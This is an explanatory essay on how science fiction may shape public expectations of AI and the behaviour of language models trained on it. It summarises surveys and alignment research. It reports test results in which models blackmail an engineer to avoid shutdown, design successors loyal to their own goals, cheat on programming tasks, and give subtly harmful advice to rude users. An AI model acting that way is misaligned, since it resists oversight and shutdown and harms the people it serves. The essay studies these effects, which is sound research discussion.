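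Interviews like these are good at showing how people talk about the future, but they can't show what caused their beliefs. A student who mentions *The Matrix* may have got a fear from the film, or may already have had the fear and used the film to explain it. There was also no comparison group, since the students had all grown up surrounded by these stories.

The students from 2024–25 relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI than those from 2021–22. The earlier students often assumed that AI wouldn't be able to make real art for the foreseeable future. Hardly any of the later students assumed this, presumably because they had seen what AI could do. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that people revise what they learned from films when they get better evidence.

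*Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which some experts complain that stories about superintelligence distract the public from AI's present problems. They may be right, but the interviews only show what experts believe about the public.

### Surveys of Americans

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe in Good Authority an experiment they ran on fear of autonomous weapons. Campaigners who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten people. Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, so they had the films in mind when they answered the questions about weapons.

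This reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did the phrase "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among those who had seen the most.

The researchers chose which questions came first, so they could test whether the reminder changed anyone's mind. They couldn't control who had spent years watching science fiction, and people who already distrust military technology may enjoy films about it going wrong, in which case the films didn't cause the distrust. The reminder's lack of effect in the whole sample also doesn't show that those years of watching had no effect. Similarly, asking adults about their school French lessons just before a French test probably wouldn't change their marks, even if the lessons had helped them learn French.

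A survey from February 2024 comes closer to superintelligence, because it was about technologies that don't exist yet. In it, 1,015 American adults said whether they supported developing ways to upload human minds to a computer and to make other planets habitable, and how likely they thought people were to succeed at each.

People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support both technologies, but only slightly more likely to expect habitable planets and, overall, no more likely to expect mind uploading. Following science news was much more strongly associated with expectations. On a likelihood scale from 0 to 3, each step up in how closely people followed the news was associated with an answer about 0.29 higher for either technology, compared with only 0.08 higher for habitable planets for each step up in watching science fiction.

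The researchers allowed for differences in age, education, income and several other things, but they questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether watching science fiction makes people keen on Mars or being keen on Mars leads them to watch it. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that films mainly spread fear. Other American surveys have also found that people who watch more science fiction are more supportive of AI, gene editing and therapeutic cloning.

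### Do people in other countries expect something different?

People in China are much more likely than Americans to tell pollsters that AI does more good than harm. Even if Chinese stories about AI are friendlier than Hollywood's, they may not explain the difference, because the two countries also differ in their politics, their news media and how fast people's lives have improved in recent decades. Any of these could affect how people feel about new technology.

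The audiences also overlap, so someone in Shanghai who is hopeful about AI may well have seen *The Terminator*. Vicsek and Pinter cite cross-national research that found Western influence on science fiction about AI all over the world, with distinct local features mainly in some Asian countries. Their Hungarian students mentioned no Hungarian science fiction.

Being hopeful about AI is also different from expecting superintelligence. The comparisons made so far don't show whether different stories lead to different expectations. To find that out, researchers would need to ask people in several countries when, if ever, they expect machines to surpass people at almost everything, and compare countries that are alike in most ways except their fiction.

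### Stories as training data

Fiction can also influence AI systems directly. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then teach it to act as a helpful assistant (post-training). The pretraining text includes stories about HAL and Skynet, as well as research papers and blog posts about how AI might deceive people. When someone tells the model that it is an AI, it may do what the AIs in that text usually do. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" when the model acts against its developers' intentions.

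Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a simple example of how this could work. Researchers fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further, on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, as if what it had learned about Pangolin applied to itself.

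Alexander Turner, who studies the problem at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He points out that AI systems often misbehave in ways that people had already described online. This may be because those people predicted correctly, because researchers find only the misbehaviour they look for, or because the models learned it from the descriptions. A science-fiction writer who commented on the article favoured the first explanation, since almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off.

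To choose between these explanations, researchers need to train otherwise similar models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained the first on ordinary internet text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, which removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

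The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

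| Training text | First set | Second set | First set, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The documents about good AI had the largest effect, and it lasted through post-training. The documents about bad AI had much less effect. The model trained on them chose the bad option 51 per cent of the time, which doesn't show a preference for bad behaviour, since random choice would give 50 per cent. After post-training, it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

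Timing mattered too. When the researchers used the documents about bad AI only at the end of pretraining, the model chose the bad option 74 per cent of the time, and still did so 43 per cent of the time after post-training. So text about bad AI can make a model behave worse, even after post-training. But real science fiction is scattered throughout a model's training text rather than concentrated at the end.

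The percentages make these results look more certain than they are. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance. The test also had the models choose between two written answers, which is much simpler than working for hours with access to someone's email.

The added documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science-fiction passages and film plots, so this was not mainly a test of fiction either. The filter removed both stories and factual writing about AI, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from 45 to 31 per cent came from removing the stories.

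Tice and colleagues tried using only stories. They added friendly AIs to old novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a loyal AI companion. They also used nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special symbol, and then told the model that it was that character. Both sets of stories worked much less well than the documents about good AI. This may be because most of the words in a story are about plot, scenery and other characters. Another possible reason is that a small model can't apply a lesson about being a good companion to a decision about deceiving its developers.

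The people who produced stories for the project viewed the results more favorably. Their *special persona training hyperstition progress report 2* calls them "mildly positive". The model that was told it was the virtuous character chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. But its training text had also been filtered, which reduces bad choices by itself, so the stories may not explain the difference.

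### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effects.

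On the two-answer questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than the small models' had been. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about bad AI usually behaved about as well as the one trained on text about good AI, and on one test it behaved better. Both behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the copies worked as agents, for example on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their behavior did not differ significantly on average.

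OpenAI suggests that training a model on text about any misbehaviour may make it more likely to notice misbehaviour. If so, removing stories about HAL from the training text could do more harm than good. The company also warns that its documents may have been too few or of the wrong kind.

Anthropic got better results with different documents. In one of its made-up test scenarios, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users.

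The stories seem to have contributed to this. When the researchers added about 12,000 of them to the other documents, blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Unlike most films about AI, these stories explained the reasons for the AI's decisions, often through its inner thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these explanations made the stories work, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect. The explanations may be why Anthropic's results were better than OpenAI's, but the companies also used different models and tests. Their findings partly agree, because blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's documents about good AI led to better results than those about bad AI.

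Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly. Their best evidence is that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a different name, which suggests that it was relying on what it had learned about AIs in general. But it could have learned this from research papers or news articles, and the researchers never tried removing science fiction from its training text. The good stories could also have improved Claude's behaviour even if science fiction hadn't caused the problem.

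The forecasters behind *AI 2027* doubt that such stories affect real systems much. In the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, they discuss an experiment in which documents about cheating made a model cheat more. They point out that fine-tuning a model on documents affects it much more than including them somewhere in its pretraining text, and that even simple post-training removed most of the cheating. Tice and colleagues have since found effects that survive post-training, but only in small models and on simple questions.

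### Learning from human characters

Stories can affect a model even if they have no robots in them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking each other for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking became rude, and the adviser responded with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. In the other 5,900, everyone stayed polite and the advice was good.

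The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations on subjects the stories didn't cover, such as home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A model that had learned only from the polite stories gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1 per cent of the time. Since the two sets of stories differed only in those 100, this is good evidence that the harmful stories caused the change.

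Models can also pick up things that the characters never say. In another test, the narrator described the body language of a character who disliked working on spreadsheets but helped with them anyway. The researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on these stories, and it became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

Models learned most from characters who resembled an AI assistant. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After fine-tuning on these stories, the model was more likely to talk about bees. Fictional machines may therefore differ in how much they influence a model. HAL, for example, is calm and polite, so it resembles a chatbot much more than the Terminator does. But nobody has tested whether HAL has more influence, and fine-tuning on a few thousand similar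 stories influences a model much more than one famous film among billions of documents.

### Behaviour and ability

These experiments changed how models behaved but had little effect on their abilities, so they don't show how capable AI will become. Tice and colleagues' ordinary model averaged 49 per cent on seven tests of knowledge and skill, while the models with added documents about good AI averaged between 45 and 47 per cent. OpenAI's three copies didn't differ significantly in science or programming.

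We should expect this, because models learn skills from text that shows how to do something, such as a mathematical proof. If a novelist writes that a computer cured cancer in an afternoon, a model can learn how such a computer talks, but not how to cure cancer.

The experiments do affect what counts as evidence. If a model blackmails an engineer in a test partly because it learned from films about AI, its behaviour doesn't independently confirm that the films were right. Similarly, a chatbot that predicts superintelligence may be repeating what it learned from novels, forecasts and company essays, so we should judge its reasons and give no extra weight to the fact that a machine made the prediction.
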